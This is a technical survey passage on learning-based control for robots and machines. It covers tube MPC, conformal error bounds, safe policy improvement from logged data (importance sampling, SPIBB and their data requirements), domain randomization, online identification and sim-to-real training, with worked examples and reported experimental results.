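An ordinary neural network can fit complicated errors but gives no confidence interval. Protoulis and Alexandridis (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems*, avoid needing one by using a stability proof to determine how the network's weights change during operation. They also require the planner to shrink a measure of the remaining deviation. They tested the method on quadcopter attitude control in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects control hardware to a simulated aircraft. This can show that the computation is fast enough, but it can't reveal errors that are missing from the simulation.

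Conformal prediction gives any learned model an error bound without assuming a particular error distribution. An engineer records the model's errors on data held out from training and takes a high quantile. With 99 recorded errors, a new error is no larger than the 95th smallest with probability at least 95 percent, provided it comes from the same conditions. For a tube, the bound must hold at every step, so she should record the largest error from each of 99 runs. Conditions are hard to keep the same, because a new bound changes the plans, and different plans take the machine to different states. *Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) cites an earlier method from the same group that builds conformal bounds into a robust planner.

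### Wide tubes and slow solvers

Engineers often object that tubes for nonlinear systems are too wide to be useful. The planner must add the error from linearizing the dynamics, which grows with the width of the tube. Most planners also treat an unknown constant, such as the drone's mass, as if it could change at every step. The same problem arises with the crate's two friction coefficients.

Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the controller will learn the constant push while it moves, and that the plan can rely on this. Suppose the scalar plant has an unknown constant push of at most 0.2 and random pushes of at most 0.02. After one step, the controller knows the constant push to within 0.02, whatever its value, and can subtract its estimate from then on. The table gives the half-width of the tube if the controller uses only this first measurement.

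| Steps ahead | Push may change at every step | Push learned, errors added separately | Push learned, shared noise tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 0.115 | 0.105 |
| Long run | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last column is narrower because the same random push affects both the first deviation and the estimate. A push that makes the deviation too large also makes the estimate too large, and the two effects partly cancel. The method of Srinivasan and colleagues tracks these connections for systems with many states. In simulations of a small car, it reduced the area of the position tube to 18 percent of the area for a planner without learning when the steering could directly cancel the unknown push, and to 53 percent when it couldn't.

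Leaving out the linearization error makes the tubes narrower, so the system can leave them. Under worst-case disturbances, an older adaptive method that omits this error kept only 95.5 percent of states inside the predicted tube, while the full method of Srinivasan and colleagues kept 100 percent.

Their planner can also choose movements to gain information. In a simulation where gusts were weaker higher up, a drone with an added reward for information flew higher than the task required so that it could learn the steady wind. With this reward, its average final distance from the goal fell from 3.4 to 1.2 cm.

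The other common objection is computation time. In the compressor simulation of Aswani and colleagues, each plan took 0.9 seconds to compute, compared with 0.3 for linear MPC. The controller was meant to act every 0.01 seconds. They reply that any plan that meets the tightened limits is safe, even if it isn't optimal. Their limits are linear, so the controller can find such a plan quickly and stop there. Faster solvers also help. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a plane, the planner of Srinivasan and colleagues had a median solve time of about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 188 and 887 for two earlier adaptive methods. The time step was 50 milliseconds, so only the new planner was fast enough.

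The method was tested on a physical Crazyflie drone whose thrust was uncertain. The planner started with an estimate of 13.5 for the acceleration at full thrust and a range from 11.5 to 15.5, while a separate measurement gave 12.26. Because the estimate was too high, the drone lost height at first. It recovered as the estimate converged after about 0.55 seconds, and it reached its goal in all 15 runs without exceeding the thrust limit. The median solve time was 8 milliseconds. Fifteen successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18 percent, and only one parameter was unknown. The half-width of the guaranteed range fell only from 2 to about 1.1.

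Srinivasan and colleagues ran their largest test on a simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables and eight damaged joints. They deliberately made the model error exceed the assumed bounds, so the guarantee didn't apply. The robot stayed stable in 38 of 40 runs, compared with 24 of 40 for the planner without learning. They attribute part of the result to their update rule, which moves the estimate towards each new measurement and, unlike set-membership learning, doesn't permanently exclude parameter values.

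Evidence from robot arms has the same limitation. The tube proof needs an error bound that holds at every step, but the constants fitted to the Franka arm's recordings don't cover all of those recordings.

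## Improving on an existing controller with a guarantee

Robust planning and tube MPC both need a bound on the model error in every state the plant may reach. But many machines already have a working controller, and their owners only want to know whether a new policy will do at least as well as this baseline. A bound on the suboptimality loss isn't enough to determine this, as the example of the machine that could work or search showed.

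Safe policy improvement is the problem of finding, from recorded data, a policy that meets this condition:

Prob[ new policy's return ≥ baseline's return - ζ ] ≥ 1 - δ

Both are returns on the plant. The owner chooses ζ, the loss she will tolerate, and δ, the acceptable chance that unrepresentative data lead to a larger one. Keeping the baseline always meets the condition, so a method is useful only if it can certify an improvement from as much data as a real machine can supply.

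### Scoring a new policy on old runs

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) estimates a new policy's return from the baseline's recorded runs, without building a model. It uses importance sampling, which weights each run by how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it. The weight is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's. If the baseline brakes with probability 0.1 in some state and the new policy with probability 0.2, a run's weight doubles each time it brakes there. The plant's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the method doesn't need them.

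The procedure has four steps:

1. Use a fifth of the runs to search for a promising candidate policy.
2. Compute the candidate's weighted return on each of the other runs.
3. From these returns, compute a lower limit that the candidate's true return exceeds with probability 1 - δ.
4. Deploy the candidate if the limit is at least the baseline's estimated return. Otherwise keep the baseline.

The candidate policy gets a single test on fresh runs because each further test gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. Testing two bad policies on the same runs can double the chance of accepting one, and a search may try thousands of policies.

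Thomas and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Using a bound that holds without extra assumptions, they certified an improvement from 900 runs, or from 400 when the search stayed close to the baseline. An approximate bound based on resampling the data needed as few as 50 runs. With δ set at 5 percent, the methods wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6 percent of the time.

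Because the method uses no model, unmodeled effects such as a bending beam or a slow motor do not invalidate its guarantee. The method also covers plants with hidden state, such as the robot whose torque depends on its battery. It assumes that the plant and its starting conditions stay as they were when the data were recorded, and Thomas and colleagues warn that otherwise the guarantee is only approximate.

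Long runs are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 10/9 per step. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of baseline runs by this average gives the number of runs of the new policy that would be equally informative. The average is 2.9 after 10 steps, but about 38,000 after 100 steps, which take two seconds at 50 corrections a second.

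An engineer can repeat the procedure with runs from each newly deployed policy. With 200 runs on Mountain Car, repeated small improvements reached a return of 0.7 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for a single improvement. But every round adds another chance of error. The original paper bounded the total chance at 2δ, and *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 5 percent, the bound reaches 50 percent after ten rounds.

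### One model for both policies

An engineer who has a model and a bound on its error can avoid the weights. She can put every kernel within the bound into an uncertainty set and accept a new policy only if its worst return over that set exceeds the baseline's best. This test is safe, but it compares the two policies' returns under different kernels.

Suppose a robot crosses a known floor and then an unknown one. The unknown floor adds 10 to the return if it grips and subtracts 10 if it is slippery. A new policy earns 1 more than the baseline by taking a shorter path across the known floor, then follows the baseline on the unknown floor.

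| Policy | Unknown floor grips | Unknown floor is slippery |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | -10 |
| New policy | 11 | -9 |

The new policy's return is 1 higher than the baseline's on either floor. The test still rejects the new policy because its worst return, -9, is below the baseline's best, 10. The test would also reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because the baseline's worst return is -10.

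The method in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, from which this example is adapted, evaluates both policies on the same kernel:

max over policies π, min over kernels P in the set, of [ return(π, P) - return(baseline, P) ]

For the robot, this worst-case difference is 1. The baseline scores 0 against itself, so the best score is never negative, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever the set contains the plant. Using the same kernel for both policies helps most when they pass through the same uncertain states, which is usually the case when the new policy is a modest modification of a working controller.

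As in the pillar example, the best policy may have to randomize. Consider one change that improves the return by 1 on a floor with good grip and by 0 on a slippery floor, and another that improves it by 1 on the slippery floor and by 0 on the other. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average improvement of 0.5, while always making the same change guarantees none.

Finding the worst-case difference between the new policy's return and the baseline's is NP-hard, even for one fixed policy and a rectangular uncertainty set. The same kernel must make the new policy's return low and the baseline's high, and one value per state can't track both.

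The paper therefore proposes an approximation that treats the model as exact for the baseline's actions, because the logs contain many examples of them. The baseline's return is then known, which leaves an ordinary robust planning problem. One test simulated a battery used to buy and sell electricity. The physics of charging is known, so the data were needed only to estimate how prices move between 10 levels, not the transitions of all 1,000 state-action pairs. The approximation gave the largest improvement in most cases, though each average covers only five runs.

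Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the approximation assumes too much. If the baseline occasionally tries every action, the approximation treats the estimated model as free of error, and the method becomes ordinary planning on that model.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

The alternative that Laroche and colleagues propose, SPIBB, uses the data where there are enough of them and the baseline everywhere else. It works as follows:

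1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the logs, and mark a pair as uncertain if its count is below a threshold N.
2. Estimate the transition kernel and the rewards from the observed frequencies.
3. Compute the current policy's return on this estimated model, starting with the baseline.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly the probability it has under the baseline. Give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.
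5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline takes four actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the last two are uncertain. The new policy keeps 0.15 and 0.05 for those, however good or bad they look, and puts 0.8 on the better of the first two. A variant lets the policy reduce the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. The variant usually did better in experiments, but it has no guarantee.

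For the basic version, the new policy meets the condition for safe improvement with

ζ = (4V_max/(1 - γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ) ) - estimated improvement

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible absolute return, and the estimated improvement is how much the new policy outperforms the baseline on the estimated model. The square root bounds the L1 error of an estimated next-state distribution after N observations, and the factor in front converts that error into an error in return, much as the simulation lemma does.

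### How much data the bound demands

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues applied this bound to a small benchmark with 25 positions and five actions, in which a boat drifts on a river. The reward rises towards a waterfall, and a boat that goes over it starts again upstream. The return is 29.5 for the baseline, 43.1 for the best policy and 20.7 for random actions. With γ = 0.95 and returns shifted to centre on zero, V_max is about 20.

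Suppose the owner accepts a loss of 8 with δ = 0.05, and ignores the estimated improvement because nobody knows it in advance. The formula then requires about 2.07 million observations of a state-action pair before the policy may change there. (Scholl and colleagues print 1,832,114, which is the value for δ = 0.95.) The resulting guarantee is a return of 21.5, barely more than random actions earn. If the owner accepts no loss and the estimated improvement is the full 13.6 between the baseline and the best policy, the formula still requires about 715,000 observations.

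Part of the required count comes from the term 2^S, which covers the case where an action can lead to any of the S states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by rewriting each transition as a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the boat goes to position 1 and, if not, whether it goes to position 2. Because each question has only two outcomes, the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. The rewriting is used only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same.

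| Threshold for the river problem | Observations per state-action pair |
|---|---|
| SPIBB bound, loss of up to 8 | 2,070,000 |
| Bound of Wienhöft and colleagues, loss of up to 8 | 1,180,000 |
| SPIBB bound, no loss, largest improvement | 715,000 |
| Best-performing threshold in the experiments | 7 |

At a threshold of 7, the formula allows a loss of over 4,000 in a problem where every return lies between 0 and 80. The threshold that engineers would use is therefore a tuning parameter supported by experimental evidence. The gap between that threshold and the one the guarantee requires grows with the size of the problem. For 100 states and four actions, even the tightest bound from Wienhöft and colleagues requires more than 10 million observations per state-action pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

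Later work tries to get more out of the same data. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relations between transition probabilities. For example, if one friction coefficient governs slipping in many states, every recorded slip is evidence about all of them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the data requirement "substantial" and combines safe improvement with a shield, which blocks actions too likely to lead to unsafe states.

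### Experiments with small thresholds

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each of several simulated problems and measured the average return of the worst 1 percent of the resulting policies. On a grid of 25 cells, the baseline's return was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. Ordinary planning on the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but it sometimes produced policies that were far worse, even from large data sets. The baseline rarely took some actions, so their effects were estimated from only one or two observations, and the planner chose actions that looked good by chance. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in almost all settings.

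Robust planning did worse than ordinary planning. Its policies kept the agent in the middle of the grid, where the data were dense and the uncertainty sets small, and never sent it to the goal. Maximizing only the robust return does not favor the baseline's risky but well-tested route.

The advantage of SPIBB depends on how good the baseline is. On random problems with 50 states and a nearly random baseline, ordinary planning was safer than SPIBB on small data sets and had a better average return. With a nearly optimal baseline, SPIBB was the only method whose worst runs still performed well. An industrial controller that engineers have tuned for years is closer to the nearly optimal baseline.

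*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a budget that lets a policy deviate a little on poorly observed actions and more on well-observed ones. The method performed better than SPIBB and came with a proof, but Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof rests on a false assumption. The assumption limits how much more uncertain the next state-action pair can be than the present one. If a state leads to n others with equal probability, each has about 1/n of the observations, so its error is larger by a factor of √n. At γ = 0.95, n = 2 already breaks this limit.

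The repaired algorithm was tested on the river problem with settings that guarantee a return of at least 21.5. The worst 1 percent of runs averaged 29.7 with 10,000 recorded steps, 30.9 with 100,000 and 35.4 with a million, compared with 29.5 for the baseline. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, so it was probably much looser than necessary. A method that estimates the variance of each action's return reached 38.0 from a million steps with a stated lower limit of 37.6, but that limit is calculated by assuming normally distributed errors and ignoring correlations between states.

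### Continuous states

On a physical machine no state recurs exactly, so every count would be one or zero. Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a sum over recorded uses of the same action, weighted toward nearby states. They tested this on a simulated helicopter with nine thrust actions, using a neural network and 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Without a threshold on the sum, the trained policies were worse than the baseline on average. With a threshold of 8 or more, even the worst 10 percent of policies beat it. The SPIBB theorem doesn't cover this sum, and the result depends on how distance between states is measured, as it does with Wasserstein distance.

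*Deep SPI* (2025) proves a guarantee for policies trained in a learned model. Its bound uses the model's reward and transition errors along the baseline's path, where the engineer can measure them. The bound applies only if the new policy raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/γ, an increase of about 5 percent at γ = 0.95 and 1 percent at γ = 0.99. An engineer who wants a very different controller has to get there in many small steps and collect new data for each. The finite-sample version of the guarantee also requires the model to compress the state into finitely many values.

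### Logs from a controller that does not explore

These methods can only certify what the logs cover, and a good controller takes nearly the same action each time it is in a given state. The scalar controller u = -0.5x always takes the same action at a given deviation, so its logs contain no other action there. SPIBB would mark every alternative as uncertain and return the baseline. Importance sampling for any other deterministic policy would give zero weight to every recorded run that doesn't match that policy.

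The river experiment avoided this by replacing a share of the baseline's actions with random ones. If that share is 10 percent and there are five actions, each alternative occurs on 2 percent of visits to a state. Collecting 7 observations of an alternative then takes about 350 visits, while collecting the 2.07 million that the bound requires takes about 100 million. If the machine made 50 decisions a second and visited all 25 positions equally often, 100 million visits to each would take about 600 days.

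When Laroche and colleagues repeated their grid experiment with data from purely random actions, ordinary planning became safe after 100 runs. Random actions do little harm in a grid or in the river task, where raising their share from 10 to 20 percent lowered the baseline's return only from 29.8 to 29.5, because the worst accident sends the boat back upstream. Scholl and colleagues, two of whom work at Siemens, name gas turbine control as a case where engineers must learn from recorded data alone because trying out actions could be unsafe, but they test only in simulation.

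Old logs may also come from human operators or from a controller whose code is lost, in which case the baseline's action probabilities are unknown. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates them from the data.

If some exploration on the plant is acceptable, the existing controller can serve as a backup to limit damage. The learner in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) acts freely until its model's uncertainty nears a set limit, then hands control back to a safe earlier policy. This works only if the earlier policy can still recover from the state the plant is in when it takes over.

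### Practising in simulation within recorded behaviour

A simulator can supply the missing experience, but as with the search policy, a policy optimized in simulation is rewarded for exploiting the simulator's errors. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) train a policy in simulation but restrict it to actions that a base policy, trained on real data, can produce for a given observation (the base policy's support).

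The base policy is a generative model trained to imitate demonstrations on the real robot. It turns an observation and random noise into an action, so different noise gives different actions. Yu and colleagues freeze this model and put it in a simulator built from a scan of the real scene, with randomized physical parameters. There they train a small steering policy to choose the noise, rewarding it only for success. The two policies then run together on the real robot without further training. The best-performing version also adds a small correction to each action, so its actions can fall slightly outside the range the base policy produces.

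Restricting the actions doesn't guarantee improvement on the robot. The simulator must also rank the available behaviours correctly by their return on the robot, although the simulated returns themselves can be wrong, as with the engine-replacement model. A simulator with too much friction, for example, might favour a light pinch that drops the object in reality, even though the base policy sometimes pinches that way. Actions that are each realizable can also combine into a sequence that nobody has recorded.

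SPIBB never gives an action that is rare in the logs more probability than the existing controller does, because its model comes from those logs. The steering policy can choose such an action every time, because the action has been tried thousands of times in simulation. The policy therefore gains much more from the same recordings, but it depends on the simulator's ranking of actions.

Yu and colleagues tested eight tasks with a multi-fingered hand on a Franka arm. Their method raised average success from 37.8 percent for the base policy to 89.9 percent, while the best alternative method reached 59.5 percent. The robot also finished tasks in 36.8 percent fewer steps. Success rose from 11 to 89 percent at pouring a ball and from 10 to 80 percent at picking up a credit card.

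The policy trained without the constraint did well in simulation but badly on the robot. In a ball-pushing task, it learned to exploit the simulator's contact model by striking the table hard and trapping the ball. When training instead penalized distance from the base policy, weak penalties still allowed dangerous strategies, and strong ones preserved the base policy's failures. On one task where the base policy succeeded 30 percent of the time, the best of five penalty strengths reached 60 percent and the steering policy reached 100 percent.

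These results come with no ζ or δ. Success rates such as 11 and 89 percent match one and eight successes in nine attempts, so the single-task figures probably come from few trials. Even ten successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. The average over eight tasks is much stronger evidence that the method works in general.

Coverage again limited what steering could achieve, and poor demonstrations helped. Yu and colleagues added 40 recordings to a set of 70 good ones for picking up a cube. With 40 more good grasps, the steered policy succeeded 40 percent of the time. With 40 deliberate misses and drops followed by recovery, it succeeded every time, although the base policy did no better than before. Steering a base policy that had learned to grasp a bottle raised its success at picking up a carrot from 22 to 67 percent, because the policy occasionally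 pinched the bottle's neck. Steering a policy trained on cups failed because that policy had never pinched anything.

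## Identifying the plant during operation instead of planning for the worst

Robust planning guards against every transition kernel in the uncertainty set for as long as the plant runs. But the plant has only one kernel, and each observed transition is evidence about it. An adaptive controller uses this evidence to identify the kernel, so that it can stop guarding against the others.

Suppose the plant in the scalar example is x' = mx + u, and the engineer knows only that the multiplier m lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The best fixed controller is u = -x, which leaves up to a fifth of the deviation after each step. A controller that remembers one transition can do better by working out m. If x = 1, u = -1 and the next deviation is 0.2, then m must be 1.2, and u = -1.2x removes the remaining deviation in one step.

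The table gives the worst-case return of both controllers from x = 1, for three ranges of m. The best possible return is 19.

| Range of m | Best fixed controller | Controller that identifies m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 18.77 | 18.81 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 18.10 | 18.53 |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 13.10 | 18.15 |

Identifying the plant barely helps for the original range, because feedback already removes most of the deviation and both controllers make the same first move. It helps a lot when the fixed controller is close to instability.

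Identification raises even the worst-case return here because m is the same in every state, which a rectangular set wouldn't require.

### What noise changes

If a random push d with a standard deviation of 0.02 acts at every step, the controller's estimate of m from one transition is off by d/x. Starting from x = 1, the typical error is 0.02, a tenth of the original uncertainty. Starting from x = 0.1, it is 0.2, no better than the engineer's initial knowledge.

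A controller that works well therefore learns slowly. Once deviations are about as large as the pushes, the typical error in its estimate after n steps is about 1/√n, however strong the pushes are. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes about 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds at 50 corrections a second. In the meantime, a residual factor of 0.2 makes the typical deviation only 2 percent larger, so not knowing m does little harm unless a large push arrives or the target moves.

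The controller can also make test movements, which reduce reward now but improve later decisions. Choosing the best balance is the dual control problem. As Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, this problem is generally intractable if the policy can be any function of its history.

### Domain randomization and memory

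An early version of domain randomization, which trains on many random simulators, varied camera images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, so that real pictures might look to the detector like one more variation. The detector was accurate to 1.5 cm on real images, and a robot used it to grasp objects in clutter.

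For control, the engineer randomizes physical parameters such as mass and friction. Each training run uses a new draw, and training maximizes the average return over all draws. A policy that does well on average can still do badly on the plant, in safety as well as in return. As *SPiDR* points out, the real cost can exceed a limit that the average simulated cost meets.

A policy that sees only the current state has to find one compromise for all the simulators. A policy with memory can use the start of a run to tell which simulator it is in, because the parameters stay fixed until the run ends. Nobody has to program this identification step, because training favours it whenever it raises the average return.

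Fujinami and colleagues give the example x' = ax + u, with a equal to 1.1 or -1.1. No controller u = kx stabilizes both systems, since a + k would have to lie between -1 and 1 for both values of a. But setting u to -0.21 times the previous step's x stabilizes both. If a is positive, successive values of x have the same sign, and if a is negative, the sign alternates. In both cases u opposes ax, and x eventually shrinks by about 15 percent per step. The controller needs only the previous value of x, not an estimate of a.

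Sometimes a linear controller with memory isn't enough. For x' = x + bu with b equal to 1.1 or -1.1, reportedly no linear controller stabilizes both systems. A nonlinear controller can, at least without noise. From x = 1 it applies u = -0.5, and the next state is either 0.45 or 1.55, which reveals the sign of b. But if b is negative, this test moves the state farther from zero.

No algorithm can determine in general how much memory a single controller needs to stabilize three or more systems, so Fujinami and colleagues lengthen the memory during training. In their test on ten simulated inverted pendulums, with masses and lengths sampled between 0.5 and 5, the cost fell substantially only once the controller used the five most recent states. They also prove that training converges to the policy that performs best on average if the sampled systems are similar enough. They acknowledge that the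 proof requires the systems to be more similar as the memory grows, although the memory is meant to handle larger differences.

Randomization also makes training harder. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025), a paper on vehicle powertrains, reports that learning a good policy from scratch is difficult when the simulator keeps changing, so it adds a model-based controller to help.

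### Estimating the parameters explicitly

Engineers can also separate identification from control. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, trained two neural networks in simulation. The first, a "universal policy", receives the state and the simulator's true parameters. The second estimates those parameters from the last three steps of states and actions, and its estimate replaces the true values during operation.

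Their first version did much worse than the policy given the true parameters. The identifier had trained only on runs in which the policy received correct parameter values. In operation, a wrong estimate led to unfamiliar movements, which made the next estimate worse. They fixed this by adding runs in which the policy acted on the identifier's wrong estimates. After three to five rounds, the system nearly matched the policy given the true parameters.

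In one test, a simulated one-legged robot hopped along a track whose friction coefficient was 0.9 except on a ten-metre stretch. With the identifier, the robot did about as well as when it was given the true coefficient, and sometimes better. A policy that always assumed 0.9 did worse.

Yu and colleagues also tested a cart that swings up a pole, using poles and weights up to about twice as large as any in training. The universal policy did much better with the identifier's estimates than with the true values, which were outside the range it had trained on. Yu and colleagues suggest that the identifier learned to switch between familiar behaviours by varying its estimate. If so, the estimate acts as an extra control signal, and engineers shouldn't treat it as a measurement of the pole. All the tests ran in the simulator used for training, not on a robot.

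Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik published in 2021, brought a similar two-stage design to hardware:

1. In simulation, train a walking policy that receives a compact code computed from the true parameters, such as load, motor strength and friction.
2. Train a second network to predict this code from about the last half-second of states and actions.

A weak motor and a heavy load can produce similar movements and require similar corrections. The second network doesn't have to distinguish them, because it predicts only the code that the policy uses.

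Kumar and colleagues ran the system on a four-legged Unitree A1 robot without further training. In hardware tests that included foam, steps and added loads, the policy did better with the second network than without it. That comparison favours adaptation, because the policy was trained with the code and then run without it. The adaptive policy also beat a policy trained from the start without parameter information, which is a fairer comparison, but that test was in simulation.

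### Bounds for randomized training

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), Chen, Hu and colleagues bound the suboptimality loss of the policy that has memory and the best average return over M simulators. Runs last H steps without discounting, and the largest possible loss is H. Their argument has two steps:

1. Construct some policy that learns during the run and loses at most C on every simulator, compared with that simulator's own best policy.
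2. The best average policy has an average loss of at most C, so its losses on the M simulators add up to at most MC. No loss can be negative, so its loss on any one simulator, including the one that matches the plant, is at most MC.

The second step allows average-case training to give a guarantee for one plant. It also makes that guarantee loose, because it assumes that all the loss could fall on that plant.

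C depends on how easily the learner can tell the simulators apart. If every pair of simulators differs by at least δ in L1 distance at some state and action, the learner can visit those states and actions, identify the plant and then act optimally. The loss then grows only with powers of log H. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) tightens this bound from the cube of log H to log H.

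Without the separation condition, the bound is

loss ≤ constant × D√(M³ H log(MH))

Here D is a limit on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. In general, no policy can avoid a loss that grows with √H. If the wrong choice loses ε per step, telling two models apart takes roughly 1/ε² steps. The loss is about 1/ε if the run of H steps is long enough to tell them apart, and about εH if it isn't. The worst case is ε = 1/√H, where both losses are about √H.

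The average loss per step therefore approaches zero as the run gets longer, but this may take a very long time. With ten simulators and D = 10, and ignoring the constant, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, or about nine hours at 50 steps a second.

The theorems also assume that one simulator matches the plant exactly. For continuous parameters, Chen and colleagues instead require that training sometimes draws a simulator close to the plant, and they divide the bound by the probability of such a draw. If the close simulators cover a tenth of the range of each of five parameters, this multiplies the bound by 100,000. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include the plant but makes close draws rarer.

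Hardware tests support the importance of varied draws. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) compares policies for a four-legged Unitree Go1 trained with 128 and with 8,192 randomized simulators. Both policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the robot the one trained with 128 was less stable and earned much less reward.

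*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known bounds on the loss from randomization need at least a finite set of actions, whereas most robots choose torques from a continuous range. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) cover continuous actions in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, but only for linear systems and a different kind of training. Their policy sees noisy sensor readings and minimizes the largest loss over all simulators in the class, rather than the average. The loss again grows with √H, and they prove that no policy can do better in general.

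In the proof, a learner starts with random actions to rule out models that could make its state estimates diverge. It then repeatedly acts on the most favourable model that still fits the data. A short recent history is enough, because the influence of old measurements fades exponentially. The proof assumes that the plant is in the class and that its deviations die out without any control. The second assumption excludes the scalar plant with m = 1.2 and any robot that falls over when its motors stop.

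### Fitting the randomization to recorded data

An engineer with recordings from the plant can use them to choose the simulators. Fickinger and colleagues analyse a method that fits a normal distribution over the parameters ξ by maximizing

sum over recorded transitions of log( average over ξ of P_ξ(s' | s, a) )

With enough data, the fitted distribution provably concentrates on the true parameters under certain conditions. These include that the plant belongs to the family of simulators, that every recorded transition has positive probability under the simulators, and that no other distribution over parameters reproduces the plant's transitions on the recorded states and actions. A robot that never slipped during recording may violate the last condition, because its data fit many friction coefficients equally well.

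This kind of theorem doesn't establish how many recordings are enough. The fitted spread also doesn't measure how uncertain the engineer should be about the model. With one recorded transition from x = 1 in the noisy scalar example, the best fit is a single simulator with no spread, although its m is typically off by 0.02. An engineer who randomizes only within the fitted spread would train on that one wrong model.

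### What can go wrong while the controller learns

Caution is most justified when mistakes are permanent. For the fast and slow machine, the unknown number is the chance of a breakdown, and the controller gets no clear evidence that it is high until the machine breaks, when it is too late to use that knowledge. The limit D in the bound of Chen and colleagues rules out such machines, and they show that without it the loss can grow in proportion to H.

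Sudden faults also favour a fixed robust controller at first. If an adaptive controller has settled on u = -0.8x and m jumps from 0.8 to 1.2, 40 percent of the deviation remains after the next step, compared with 20 percent for the fixed controller u = -x. Without noise, the adaptive controller recovers one step later. With noise, it has to average over many transitions. If deviations are around 0.1, an estimation error of 0.02 requires about 100 transitions, so at 50 corrections a second the controller may need two seconds to register the fault fully. A shorter average reacts faster but makes the estimate noisier. Slow drift causes a smaller version of the same problem. A robust policy's guarantee covers both cases if the plant stays inside the uncertainty set.

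Some parameters can be identified only in situations where they matter. Walking slowly on a dry floor provides little information about how much grip is left, and the first slip may cause a fall.

Adaptation can itself destabilize a system. For example, a controller might estimate m from only the last transition. When the deviation is 0.001, a disturbance of 0.02 moves the plant to about 0.02. The controller attributes the whole movement to m and overestimates it by 20, so its next correction sends the plant to about -0.4, which is 20 times the size of the disturbance. The larger deviation then gives a good estimate and the plant settles down, but once the deviation is small again, another disturbance can cause the same error.

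Errors in the form of the model can make an adaptive controller unstable. In the 1980s, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that this could happen even to controllers with stability proofs if the plant had fast dynamics that the model left out. For example, a constant disturbance can make the controller keep raising its gain until it excites those dynamics.

The argument for adaptation is that caution reduces performance at every step. In the earlier tube example, the planned deviation was limited to 0.56 until the controller learned the parameter, and to 0.94 afterwards. Without adaptation, a machine that earns most near its limit would give up that difference for its whole working life. If a robot carries a constant load and can safely make small errors, it loses much less performance by spending a few seconds learning.

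### Continuing to train on the robot

Yu's policy and Rapid Motor Adaptation keep their network weights fixed after training and change only the estimate. Continuing to train the policy on the robot can also correct errors that no simulator parameter describes. As and colleagues studied this in more than 100 training runs on the Go1, a Franka arm that lifts a cube using camera images, and a remote-controlled race car that must park at a target. After training only in simulation, the arm found the cube but often failed to lift it, and the car often overshot the target.

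Continuing the training often made the policies worse. The learning method uses a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action, and an actor, the policy network that learns to prefer actions with high estimates. The critic's estimates come from the simulator, and some are wrong on the robot. The actor again exploits model error, now during operation, by moving towards actions that the critic overestimates. The robot then reaches states where the estimates are even less reliable.

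The most important fix was to update the actor only once for every 20 updates of the critic, and by smaller amounts. If each critic update removes a tenth of the critic's remaining error, 20 updates leave 12 percent of it. Without this change, training failed to improve the policy on any of the three robots. Collecting data with the starting policy before the first update also made training more stable on the Go1 and the car, but this wasn't necessary for the arm. Reusing data from earlier training runs sped up learning on every robot.

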